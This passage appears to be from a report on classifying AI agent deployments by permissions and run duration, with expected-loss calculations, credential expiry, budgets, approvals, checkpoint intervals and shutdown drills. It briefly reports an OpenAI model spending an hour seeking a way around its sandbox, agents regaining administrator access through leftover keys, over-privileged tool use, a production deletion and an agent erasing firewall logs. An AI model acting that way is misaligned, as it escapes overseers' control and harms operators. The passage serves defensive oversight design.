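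The migration would count as High under Stanford's scheme if the records were administrative data. It is less clear which agent type it fits, because it resembles an individual assistant if it uses the engineer's own credentials, but its results affect a whole department. No criterion mentions run duration, and a three-week run could start and finish between two annual reviews.

### Listing risks instead of assigning a level

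The Agentic Risk & Capability Framework, a different framework with the same abbreviation, gives no overall level. Khoo, Foo and Lee developed it at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and describe it in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025).

The assessor records three kinds of input: the system's components (the model, instructions, tools and memory), its design (how the agents are arranged, what they can access and how they are monitored), and its capabilities (the actions it can carry out by itself, such as running code or making payments). Each input maps to entries in a register of known risks. The organization scores each entry from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and keeps those that reach its chosen thresholds. The result is a list of risks with technical controls for each.

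In one worked example, a research agent starts with 38 possible risks. With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 remain, requiring 17 controls. An agent that builds simple web applications starts with 48 risks, of which 25 remain. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gap is due to the lower likelihood threshold of 3 set by the second agent's company.

A list has advantages over a tier because it names specific risks and pairs each one with a way to address it. For the monitor, the list would include overwhelming a database with repeated queries, which is easy to miss when the agent is described as "read-only". For the migration, it would include deleting files or tables.

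In the worked examples, a risk seems to qualify only if its impact and likelihood scores both meet their thresholds. If so, the organization would not have to control a catastrophic risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2. This is a serious weakness, and an assessor who uses this method should let the highest impact score qualify a risk by itself.

Run duration could be considered when judging likelihood, but the framework doesn't set a period over which to judge likelihood. The register includes runaway feedback loops and failures that go unnoticed because of poor monitoring. Both get worse over time, though neither is tied to a specific number of hours.

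### How the two deployments compare

| Scheme | Fraud monitor | Three-week migration | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | L5 | L4 | Monitor |
| AWS | Scope 1 by access, Scope 4 by operation | Scope 3 | Depends on the scope chosen |
| Huang | 1C, score 3 | 3C, score 9 | Migration |
| *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* | Tier 3 | Tier 2 or 3 | Monitor, or equal |
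| Stanford | Meets criteria for all three tiers | High | Equal, if the highest tier counts |
| Khoo and colleagues | A list of risks | A list of risks | No ranking |

Much of the disagreement arises because the schemes measure different things. The five levels rank the monitor higher because nobody directs it, while Huang ranks the migration higher because it has write access. The twelve dimensions include both facts, but the result depends on the highest score, and data sensitivity is among the monitor's highest. An operator who picks a scheme is therefore also choosing which kind of risk to put first, perhaps without noticing.

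If the migration took twenty minutes instead of three weeks, its class would stay the same in all five schemes that assign one. But its agent-hours would fall by a factor of about 1,500. At the illustrative rate of 0.002 incidents per agent-hour, the probability of at least one incident would fall from about 64% to about 0.07%.

AWS and Stanford use a deployment's class to decide how much monitoring and review it gets, but the need for both depends on how long the deployment runs. Their classes leave out run duration, which would be defensible if the classes described only the kind of harm an agent could do.

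### Fixed categories or moving measurements

Some critics think that any fixed class soon becomes wrong, and adding a field for hours would not satisfy them. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, argue that agents change along several dimensions while in use, often without crossing a threshold that would prompt reclassification. Developers update the models, the data change, and people come to rely on the results.

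One proposed scheme tracks who actually makes the decisions (decision authority), how independently the system works (process autonomy), and how responsibility for the outcome is divided among the people and organizations involved (accountability). An organization would measure all three continually and tighten its oversight when a system crossed a threshold.

One of their thresholds lies between giving information and having authority. The fraud team might investigate every alert in the first month, but a year later freeze every flagged account without investigating. The monitor still has read-only access and stays in Huang's cell 1C, but in practice its alerts now determine which accounts are frozen. Engin and Hand report that this has happened in lending, where reviewers increasingly deferred to software meant only to support their decisions.

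A deployment crosses another threshold when people can no longer check every result and start to rely on samples. The migration could cross it within a single run, if the engineer reads every change on the first day but has too many to read by the third week. The AWS scheme would classify the agent as Scope 3 throughout.

A third threshold separates individual from collective behavior. The OpenAI agents that set up a message board crossed it in July, although each had started as a separate run. A classification assigned to a single agent would not have reflected the change.

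The argument for categories is that organizations need them to assign duties. A developer has to know before starting work whether a deployment needs board approval. If the requirements depend on measurements that keep changing, nobody can plan for them, and a manager who wants a project approved has a reason to argue for moving a threshold.

Engin and Hand write that categories "remain essential for decision-making" and warn that rules which react to every small fluctuation would cause confusion. They propose a hybrid in which a category, such as a risk tier in the EU's AI Act, would set the minimum requirements, and measurements would determine how oversight changes within that category. Organizations could no longer count on a permanent label, but they would know the process by which their label could change.

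Given that concession, the dispute is mostly about whether the dimensions can be measured. Khoo and colleagues find the approach appealing in theory but think the dimensions are hard to quantify and the thresholds hard to set. Engin and Hand leave validated measures to future work, but answer that economists built useful measures of inflation and national output by combining many components, and that lenders regularly adjust the credit scores they require for a loan.

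Credit scoring is a weaker precedent than it seems. A lender finds out which borrowers repay, so it can check whether a threshold works. Few operators have comparable records of what their agents did wrong.

Some of the suggested measures are also ambiguous. Engin and Hand propose that hospitals track how often clinicians override a diagnostic system. If the rate falls from 20% to 2%, the system may have improved, or the clinicians may have stopped checking it. The hospital would have to review a sample of the cases independently to tell which.

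Their case is strongest where measurement is easy. An operator can log a run's hours, the number of copies and the share of changes that a person reviewed. The share of reviewed changes would help measure two of the three dimensions, though none of these figures is itself a dimension. An operator could assign duties by a simple category and use such figures to decide when to reconsider the category.

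### Whether the schemes work

None of these publications reports testing whether different assessors reach the same result or whether agents in higher classes have more incidents. Khoo and colleagues state that neither their framework nor Engin and Hand's has been evaluated empirically. The scores in the TrustX paper are illustrations, and the certification test in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is only a proposal. AWS says it developed its scopes while working with customers, which is some reason to think they address real concerns but isn't evidence that they sort agents correctly.

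A test of agreement would be cheap. Two assessors could classify the same 50 deployments without consulting each other. The raw percentage of matches would be misleading if most agents fell into one tier. Suppose each assessor puts 80% of deployments in Tier 3 and the rest in Tier 2. Even if they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If they actually agreed on 75%, their agreement beyond chance would be:

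(0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between assessors on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company with a kappa of 0.22 could not rely on the tiers, because an agent's controls would depend heavily on who assessed it.

Testing whether a scheme predicts incidents would take much longer. An operator would record each deployment's class at approval, then later compare the classes by incidents per agent-hour and by severity. Suppose the true rates are 0.002 incidents per agent-hour in the lower tier and 0.004 in the higher one. After 1,000 agent-hours in each, the operator should expect two incidents in the lower tier and four in the higher. If incidents occur independently, there is about a 27% chance that the lower tier will have at least as many as the higher one, so a small company could easily conclude that a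 sound scheme had failed.

Controls complicate the comparison further. If the higher tier gets closer supervision and the supervision works, its agents may have fewer incidents than the rest, so the operator would also have to count the harmful actions that the controls blocked.

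## Classifying three deployments by scope and duration

An operator can include run duration in a classification by estimating the expected loss in dollars. This is the number of agent-hours, times the incident rate per agent-hour, times the average loss per incident.

The example here uses one software-maintenance agent in three deployments. Every figure is illustrative, including the rate of 0.002 incidents per agent-hour.

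- Deployment A reads one code repository for 20 minutes to answer an engineer's question. In an incident, it might copy a password from the code into a ticket that the whole company can see. Replacing the password costs $500.
- Deployment B works for 10 hours on a test branch, a separate copy of the code that customers never receive. It might overwrite a test database that other teams share, which costs $5,000 in lost work.
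- Deployment C runs all month, or 720 hours, and can change the production system that customers use. It might cause an outage or delete customers' records, at an average cost of $400,000.

| Deployment | Agent-hours | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.00067 | 0.07% | $0.33 per run |
| B | 10 | 0.02 | 2% | $100 per run |
| C | 720 | 1.44 | 76% | $576,000 a month |

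The loss per incident is the hardest figure to estimate. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two US Federal Reserve System economists writing in a personal capacity, estimate it with a method borrowed from bank lending. They multiply the size of the harm by the share that nobody recovers. The recovered share is the chance that someone notices the harm in time, times the chance that they can then repair it.

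Suppose an incident in C does $1 million of damage if nobody catches it. Staff catch 75% of such incidents in time, and 80% of their repairs succeed. The recovered share is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the average loss is $400,000 per incident. If better backups raised the repair success rate to 95%, the average loss per incident would fall to $287,500 and C's expected loss to $414,000 a month.

### Why the two factors multiply

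C differs from B in both permissions and hours. Changing one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| | 20 minutes | 10 hours | 720 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's permissions | $0.33 | $10 | $720 |
| B's permissions | $3.33 | $100 | $7,200 |
| C's permissions | $267 | $8,000 | $576,000 |

Giving B as many hours as C raises its expected loss by $7,100, and giving it C's permissions raises the loss by $7,900. An assessor who added both increases to B's original $100 would predict an expected loss of $15,100 for C, which is less than 3% of the correct figure.

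The increases in scope and duration multiply because the agent holds its wider permissions for every hour of the run. B could cause a $5,000 incident in any of its 10 hours, while C could cause a $400,000 incident in any of its 720 hours. C runs 72 times as long and an incident costs 80 times as much, so its expected loss is 72 × 80 = 5,760 times as large.

B's expected loss would also be $8,000 per run if its build server held a credential for the production system, because B could then reach production indirectly.

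### Which to cut first

Halving either the hours or the loss per incident halves the expected loss, so the formula alone gives no reason to cut one rather than the other. The operator should cut whichever can be reduced most without spoiling the work.

In C, that is probably scope. If the agent only needs to prepare fixes, the company can give it B's permissions and have an engineer install them. This cuts the expected loss from $576,000 to $7,200 a month, and the agent still works around the clock. Cutting the run to 10 hours would reduce the expected loss almost as much, but the company would lose 710 hours of maintenance. If it made up the time with 71 more 10-hour runs, the expected loss would return to $576,000.

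The system has to enforce the narrower scope. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* got its best results by showing agents each tool's privilege and instructing them to use the least powerful one, but still concluded that enforcement was necessary.

If the agent's job is to install fixes itself, it needs production access, but perhaps not all month. Suppose it still runs for 720 hours, with C's permissions for the 10 hours when it is repairing something and A's permissions for the other 710, when it is only watching the system. Its expected loss is 710 × 0.002 × $500 = $710 for watching and $8,000 for repairs, or $8,710 in total.

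Limiting run time also saves more where permissions are wide. Shortening a run by one hour saves $800 in deployment C, $10 in B and $1 in A.

### Many short runs

Deployment A is worth assessing despite its small size because engineers may use it often. If they run it 500 times a month, it accumulates 167 agent-hours and 0.33 expected incidents. The expected monthly loss is about $167, which is more than the expected loss from one run of B, and the chance of at least one incident in a month is about 28%. A limit on run duration would not reduce this exposure because no run lasts longer than 20 minutes.

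In a close parallel from computer security, *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) estimates how likely attackers are to break into each of a company's machines and adds the results. Many fairly safe machines can contribute more risk than a few dangerous ones, which a ranking of individual machines would not show. The 500 runs of A could also fail together if they all read one file containing a malicious instruction.

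### The grid

The grid below has three bands for scope, three for total agent-hours in a month, and three classes based on expected monthly loss. Low means up to $1,000, Medium up to $10,000 and High anything above that. A company could instead use its managers' existing spending-approval limits.

| Scope | Up to 1 agent-hour | Over 1 and up to 12 | Over 12 and up to 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only | Low (A, one run) | Low | Low (A, 500 runs) |
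| Changes test copies | Low | Low (B) | Medium |
| Changes live systems | Low | Medium | High (C) |

The classification separates agents that can only read from agents that can change test copies because an agent that can write may damage colleagues' work as well as disclose information. It then separates changes that staff can discard from changes that affect customers before anyone reviews them. An assessor should classify an agent by what it can actually affect, so B belongs in the bottom row if its build server can install code on the production system.

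The boundaries for hours come from the bottom row. An agent with C's permissions adds $800 of expected loss an hour, so the total reaches $1,000 after 1.25 hours and $10,000 after 12.5 hours, which the grid rounds down to 1 and 12. The upper limit of 720 hours is one agent running all month. Two agents with B's permissions running all month would total 1,440 hours and have an expected loss of $14,400, which is High.

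Each cell has the class of the longest exposure it allows, so the grid can overstate the risk of shorter runs. For example, an agent with B's permissions that runs for 50 hours is Medium, although its expected loss is only $500. An operator who disagrees with a class can do the full calculation. If the company measures a different incident rate or uses different losses, it has to redraw the boundaries.

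*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* expects coding assistants that run workflows of 30 minutes or more to fall in its medium or high tier, and those connected to production to fall in the high tier. It does not explain the 30-minute threshold. The grid's rating for C matches ARC's, but its rating for B is lower because B's mistakes do little harm.

### Autonomy and reversibility beside the grid

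Two facts about each deployment belong next to its class as separate entries.

| Deployment | Autonomy | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A | An engineer starts each run and reads the answer | Staff can replace a leaked password but can't make people forget what they read |
| B | It works alone, and an engineer reviews the branch afterwards | Staff can discard the branch and restore the test database |
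| C | It acts without approval, and an alarm calls an engineer if the system fails | Staff can restore old code, but perhaps not lost records |

Multiplying the expected loss by an autonomy score would count some risk twice, because the incident rate and the loss already depend on how closely people supervise the agent. *Recursive Governance* (2026) has a similar overlap. It scores impact from 1 to 10 and autonomy separately from 1 to 5, but its example of the highest impact is write access to a trading system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", which partly describes the agent's autonomy.

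The separate entry still helps the assessor check the row. If an engineer must approve every change before C makes it, C can only propose changes, so it may belong in a lower row. If the engineer reviews changes afterwards, C stays in its current row, although quicker detection may reduce the average loss.

Reversibility needs its own entry because it may not be visible in an average. In the calculation for C, staff recover everything in 60% of incidents and nothing in the other 40%, so each incident costs either nothing or $1 million. The average loss is $400,000, but the company has to be able to survive a loss of $1 million.

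### Testing the classes

The classes depend on assumptions that may be wrong, so the assessor should change the assumptions and see which classes change.

In one test, the incident rate triples after the first 20 hours of a run, as it might if the agent lost an instruction. C's expected incidents become 20 × 0.002 + 700 × 0.006 = 4.24, and its expected loss rises to about $1.7 million. A and B end too soon to be affected. If the rate tripled after only five hours, B's expected loss would double to $200, but B would still be Low.

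Short runs avoid the rise if each starts afresh. The 500 runs of deployment A would still have an expected loss of $167, compared with about $460 for one continuous 167-hour run.

The evidence doesn't justify assuming a tripled rate by default, since METR's data are not enough to determine whether failure rates rise during a task. But tripling may also understate the increase. Zhao calculates that Merlet Echavarría's results from repeated runs in the same data correspond to a k of about 1.6 in the Weibull formula, where 1 would mean a constant rate. If C's incidents followed that curve, and it still had 0.02 expected incidents in its first 10 hours, it would have about 19 in 720 hours, with an expected loss of about $7.5 million. Because those results concern failed tasks rather than incidents, the calculation shows the risk of extrapolating from short trials but is not an estimate for C.

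In a second test, wider permissions raise the rate as well as the loss. A's rate stays at 0.002, B's doubles to 0.004 and C's quadruples to 0.008. B's expected loss rises to $200 per run and C's to $2.3 million a month.

Experiments give some reason to expect such an effect. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, six of eleven models used needlessly powerful tools in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 used one immediately in only five of 544 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. An agent with C's permissions can switch to a production tool in this way, but B has no such tool.

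Wider reading permissions can also expose an agent to more hostile text. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports on about 33,800 test runs with planted malicious instructions. The corresponding failure occurred in 20.4% of the runs where the instructions reached the agent and in 0.2% of the runs where they did not.

A survey by Teleport (2026) found 4.5 times as many security incidents at companies whose AI systems had excessive permissions. This is weak evidence that excessive permissions raise incidents fourfold, because Teleport sells access controls and careless companies may have both excessive permissions and more incidents for other reasons. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that the survey's definition of AI included chat-based operations and communication between machines, so the figure isn't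 specific to agents.

If the effect is real, it strengthens the case for cutting scope first. At these rates, reducing C's permissions to B's would cut its expected loss by a factor of 160, compared with a factor of 72 for reducing its hours to B's.

The last test applies the override for irreversible harm. Suppose production access lets the agent delete all customer records and the only backups, which would bankrupt the company. Every deployment with that access then becomes High, including a 20-minute run with an expected loss of $267. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS to argue that an exposed production system is an urgent problem even if nobody knows how often such incidents happen.

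| Case | Original class | Rate triples after 20 hours | Wider permissions raise the rate | Override for production access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one run | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| A, 500 runs | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| B | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| B's permissions, 720 hours | Medium | High ($21,200) | High ($14,400) | Medium |
| C's permissions, 20 minutes | Low | Low | Medium ($1,067) | High |
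| C's permissions, 10 hours | Medium | Medium | High ($32,000) | High |
| C | High | High | High | High |

Deployments A, B and C are so far apart that they keep their classes in every test. The tests matter for mixed cases, where either the permissions or the hours are modest. An operator who has approved a mixed case as Medium should check whether the tested change could happen in that deployment.

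Whether the override applies also depends on the details of the deployment. If the company moves the backups out of the agent's reach, production access may no longer trigger it. Deployment A could trigger it if the repository contains the private key that the company uses to sign software updates. A thief with that key might be able to send every customer malicious software that their computers would accept as a genuine update, so the $500 estimate would be far too low.

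Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of spending on detection and repair can make a deployment acceptable if it exceeds the limit on irreversible harm. This supports treating such harm separately. The proof assumes that review can't intercept the action, so it doesn't cover deployments where a person must approve the action beforehand.

### Comparison with published calculations

Nagaraj and Lee's main formula is the closest published match to this method. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts, systems or money the agent can reach. They intend it for a short episode such as one customer session. For C it would give 76% × $400,000, or about $305,000, because it uses the probability that any harm occurs and ignores the possibility of a second incident.

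They also explain that multiplying separate averages can underestimate the expected loss, because an attacker may cause harmful actions, hide them from staff and obtain wider access all at once. In their illustrative simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages for this reason. The same correction would move both Medium cases in the table to High.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds two factors to the usual probability and impact: how much the agent can change without a person, and how many later steps the failure affects before someone catches it. Both help estimate the loss, but C's $400,000 already includes them, so multiplying by them would exaggerate the result.

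*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also calculates losses in dollars, but for each run's actual sequence of actions. In a simulated set of customers, prices based only on the product differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for prices that also used the customer, task and actions. The researchers' own rules generated those losses, so the comparison doesn't show that the dollar amounts are right. They say the results are not final insurance rates. Their formula also gives read-only actions a loss of zero, so Deployment A would have an expected loss of zero however often it ran. This overlooks losses from leaked passwords and private data.

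*AURA* (2025) has a language model score an agent's actions on several dimensions and combines the scores into an index. An operator can use the index to rank agents but can't compare it with the price of a better backup.

Insurers face the same lack of data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) multiplies severity, probability and exposure, and would ideally measure exposure by AI usage, such as the number of requests to the model. It reports that public incident databases rarely include costs, and suggests estimating probabilities from performance tests until insurers have enough claims. However, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an experiment with 6,560 trials and cautions that even this does not establish an incident rate for production.

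Ranges therefore convey the uncertainty in these estimates better than single figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) samples repeatedly from ranges given by experts to produce a distribution of possible losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Both papers concern attackers who use AI, but an operator can apply the same method to its own estimates.

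If the true incident rate for each deployment could be ten times lower or higher than 0.002, B's expected loss is between $10 and $1,000, and C's is between $57,600 and $5.76 million. C remains High and B remains Low, though only just. If the losses per incident could also be wrong by a factor of ten, B's expected loss could reach $10,000 and C's could fall to $5,760, so it would be uncertain which is larger.

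Estimates within a factor of ten are sometimes possible with little data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that early nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years.

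## Setting limits and revising them in operation

After classifying a deployment, an operator has to choose limits that suit the ways the agent could cause harm. No time limit could have prevented the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, but a narrower credential or a required approval could have. If a billing agent keeps sending wrong invoices, however, stopping it early prevents most of the harm.

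| How the harm happens | Example | Limit that helps most | Limit that helps little |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, and irreversibly | Deleting a database and its backups | Removing the permission, or requiring approval first | Checkpoints |
| Gradually | Sending wrong invoices | Checkpoints and a cap on actions | A credential that expires next month |
| Through many small costs | Repeating a paid request all night | A spending cap | A permission check on each request |
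| After the run ends | Leaving a login that still works | Expiring credentials and a full shutdown | A limit on run duration |

### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission ends at a set time or when the task is finished. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends credentials that expire when the task is complete. It also recommends granting extra permissions only for the part of a task that needs them, and withdrawing them as soon as that part is done. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released this joint guidance with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026).

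The ten coding agents described earlier each worked for 24 hours but held 90-day tokens. Together the tokens gave 21,600 hours of access for 240 hours of work. If each token had expired when its job ended, a thief would have had one day to use a stolen token instead of 90. Expiry doesn't reduce what an agent can do while its credential is valid, so the credential's permissions also have to be narrow.

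The system that receives a request has to check the permission every time. In one scenario from the guidance, a customer-support agent's permissions are checked only at startup. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent, and the agent keeps relying on the old approval to use sensitive account functions.

An agent that can renew its own credential effectively has a permanent one. For a long job, the operator can have the reviewer issue a new credential at each checkpoint, lasting slightly longer than the time until the next review. If nobody reviews the work, the credential expires and the agent loses its access.

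### Budgets for time, actions and money

A budget stops an agent when it reaches a set total, even if every action was permitted. A faster model can do more in an hour, so an operator should usually limit the number of actions as well as the time.

*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Singapore government agency IMDA, describes an agent from the company Cyber Sierra that fills in security questionnaires. Two automatic checks assess each answer, and the system ends the run if the agent can't pass both within three attempts. An operator could apply the same rule to blocked actions and stop an agent after the third one. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour looking for a way around its sandbox, and a rule like this might have stopped it much sooner.

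Another of IMDA's examples is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to the base salaries plus a margin. If the salaries total $200,000 and the margin is $10,000, the ceiling would stop the agent from paying everyone twice, but not from paying one employee's $5,000 salary twice. Preventing that requires a separate rule allowing only one salary payment per person each month.

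*AI Agents in Action* (World Economic Forum, 2026) suggests spending caps, per-task cost limits and request rate limits, because an agent stuck in a planning loop can run up large bills. It also states that an agent directing others cannot give them authority it doesn't have. Budgets need the same rule, because an agent with a 10-hour budget that can start ten helpers with 10 hours each really has a budget of 110 agent-hours.

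The operator also has to decide what happens when a budget runs out. An agent that stops halfway through a database migration may leave some records in both databases and others in neither. It should reserve enough of its budget to finish or undo the current batch.

### Approving selected actions

People can't approve every action an agent takes. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving an hour of its work takes a person 100 minutes. If only irreversible actions need approval, and they make up 0.8% of the total as in Anthropic's sample, the person gets about 1.6 requests an hour.

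IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behavior, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its work. Users may add their own thresholds, for example for large purchases. Under the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, the system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, it could misjudge a risky action as safe and take it without approval.

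Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, divides its internal IT requests into three groups. An agent handles 60%, such as password resets, and only the user confirms the result. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. People handle the remaining 10%, including security changes, without the agent. A reviewer audits a sample of the automatic cases every two weeks. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in software licenses. The example shows that the division is workable, but Dayos gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether the division is safe.

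Approvals should also expire. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's examples, approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a shell command can be permanent. Permanent approval conflicts with the framework's own advice that an agent's authority should generally end with a session or at a set time. Tencent reduces the risk by requiring new approval if a later command looks suspicious.

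### Approval fatigue and the cost of restrictions

People who see many approval requests may start approving them without reading them. IMDA and the World Economic Forum both warn about this, but neither provides measurements of how quickly their attention declines. The rise in automatic approval among Anthropic's experienced users could reflect fatigue, justified trust or convenience.

Operators can collect better evidence themselves. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving actions carelessly or that the agent is performing well. The World Economic Forum recommends testing supervisors on cases with known answers, which can distinguish between these explanations.

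For example, an operator could mix 20 bad requests into the normal queue, after making sure that none can take effect. If a reviewer catches 14, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. Comparing detection rates in the first and last hours of a shift would measure fatigue directly, though detecting a modest decline would take many more than 20 bad requests.

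Enforced limits can replace some approvals. Singapore's GovTech learned from its first release of coding agents that it needed to reduce the burden on approvers. It now lets users choose a sandbox in which the agent can run some commands without asking for approval.

Restrictions also cost money because they block some legitimate work. Suppose narrower permissions block 11% of the 500 monthly runs in Deployment A, as the better version of Noyan's software might, and a person spends $10 worth of time resolving each case. That costs $550 a month, more than A's entire expected loss of about $167. For Deployment C, cutting permissions to B's level saves almost $569,000 a month, so a few hundred such interruptions would cost little by comparison.

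### Calculating the checkpoint interval

When harm builds up over time, the operator has to balance the cost of reviews against the damage done between them. If a review costs c dollars and the operator runs one every T hours, reviews cost c/T dollars an hour.

Incidents occur at a rate of r per hour, and each causes d dollars of damage an hour until the next review. An incident is equally likely to begin at any point between two reviews, so it lasts T/2 hours on average and causes dT/2 dollars of damage. Multiplying by r gives expected damage of rdT/2 dollars an hour. The total hourly cost is:

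c/T + rdT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−c/T² + rd/2 = 0

T = √(2c/(rd))

If a review costs $50, an undetected incident does $10,000 of damage an hour and the rate is the illustrative 0.002, then T = √(100/20) = √5, or about 2.2 hours.

| Interval | Reviews, per hour | Expected damage, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
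| 30 minutes | $100 | $5 | $105 |
| 1 hour | $50 | $10 | $60 |
| 2.2 hours | $22 | $22 | $45 |
| 4 hours | $13 | $40 | $53 |
| 8 hours | $6 | $80 | $86 |
| 24 hours | $2 | $240 | $242 |

The best review interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the incident rate, so even fairly large errors in the estimated rate have a limited effect. If the true rate is ten times higher than estimated, the best interval is about 42 minutes, and if it is ten times lower, about seven hours. In either case, an operator who keeps reviewing every 2.2 hours pays 74% more than necessary.

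The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily until the next review stops it, and doesn't account for immediate harm. If each incident also causes an instant loss of $400,000, this adds $800 an hour whatever the review interval, so the formula still gives 2.2 hours. The operator has to prevent that loss by changing permissions or requiring approval before the agent acts.

It also assumes that every review finds the problem. If each review catches an incident with probability q, the average incident lasts T(1/q − 1/2) hours instead of T/2. At the 70% detection rate in the earlier example, the best interval falls to 1.6 hours and the total cost rises to $61 an hour. The cost would be higher still if a reviewer who misses an error once is likely to miss it again.

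Because reviewers get fatigued, checking more often can raise the total cost while shortening incidents only slightly. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of incidents when checking every four hours, but only 40% when checking every hour. The average incident lasts about 2.4 hours with four-hour checks and 2.0 hours with hourly checks. Hourly checks take four times as much work, and the total cost rises from $61 to $90 an hour.

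The interval also has to change with the deployment. If ten copies work at once and a single $50 review covers them all, the combined rate is 0.02 incidents an hour and the best interval is about 42 minutes. If one agent's incident rate triples after it loses an instruction, its best interval falls to 1.3 hours. The operator can add a checkpoint whenever the harness compresses the agent's instructions, instead of waiting for the next scheduled one.

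An agent has to wait at a checkpoint, so c should account for the delay. If nobody is available overnight, the agent should wait until morning unless stopping would cause harm.

### Reviewing whole runs

A checkpoint review should cover the whole run, as OpenAI's monitor does, rather than only the latest action or the final result. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and conclude that a single pass-or-fail check is less informative for longer tasks. Researchers increasingly evaluate the individual steps as well.

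The reviewer therefore needs a record of what has changed since the last review, including blocked actions, new permissions, saved notes and rules missing from summaries. The agent must not be able to alter this record. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its broad permissions allow it to delete the logs. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it.

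Reviewers can't read everything immediately. IMDA suggests leaving minor alerts for a scheduled review and pausing the agent for serious ones. If the approval system fails or no supervisor can be reached, the agent's actions should be denied by default.

### Shutting down an agent completely

Because an agent's logins, scheduled jobs and helpers can outlast its own process, in an emergency the operator should:

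1. Revoke the agent's credentials, which cuts off every copy that uses them.
2. Stop the agent, its helpers and any automatic restarts.
3. Cancel emails, payments and other actions still waiting to run.
4. Search for accounts and keys the agent created, and replace any secrets it could read.
5. Keep its saved notes away from other agents until someone has checked them.

The search matters because agents at OpenAI regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage. Short expiry times also help, since some systems don't check whether a token has been revoked and accept it until it expires.

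The World Economic Forum expects an organization to confirm, before releasing an agent, that it can promptly pause the agent, revoke its access and reverse its work. A July follow-up to the joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also lists ways to interrupt or halt agents. A realistic drill would end with someone trying each of the agent's old credentials to check that they no longer work.

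### What an incident-free record proves

An operator may want to relax the limits after an agent has worked for some time without an incident. Under the constant-rate model, the probability of no incidents in N agent-hours is exp(−rN). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

exp(−rN) = 0.05

r = −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

A 95% upper bound on the incident rate is 3/N, because a clean record of length N would occur less than 5% of the time if the true rate were higher.

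| Agent-hours without an incident | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 720 | 0.0042 |
| 1,500 | 0.002 |
| 15,000 | 0.0002 |

Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.002 therefore takes 1,500 incident-free hours. One agent would need about nine weeks of continuous work. Ten copies would need just over six days, but only if they fail independently. A single incident raises the requirement to about 2,370 hours.

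An agent that is safer than the limit can easily fail this test. If its true rate is 0.001 incidents per hour, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 hours without an incident. An operator who requires a trial with no incidents should choose an agent that is much safer than the limit, or else run a longer trial that allows a few minor incidents.

Undetected incidents weaken the evidence. If monitoring finds only half of all incidents, the bound doubles, and the trial has to last 3,000 hours to restore it. The trial must also include enough of the risky work. An agent that makes one payment every 10 hours makes only 150 payments in 1,500 hours, so even if no incidents are recorded, the upper bound is about 2% per payment.

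### Which evidence survives a change

The World Economic Forum recommends linking test evidence to the exact configuration that produced it. But the operator doesn't always have to discard the whole count when the configuration changes, because some changes affect only part of the risk.

| Change | Evidence to collect again | Evidence that may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The incident rate for all work | Tests of permissions, though a more capable model may find new ways around them |
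| New tool | The rate for actions with that tool, and for combinations with other tools | The rate for old actions, if the agent still does them in the same way |
| New task | The rate for that task | The rate for the old tasks |

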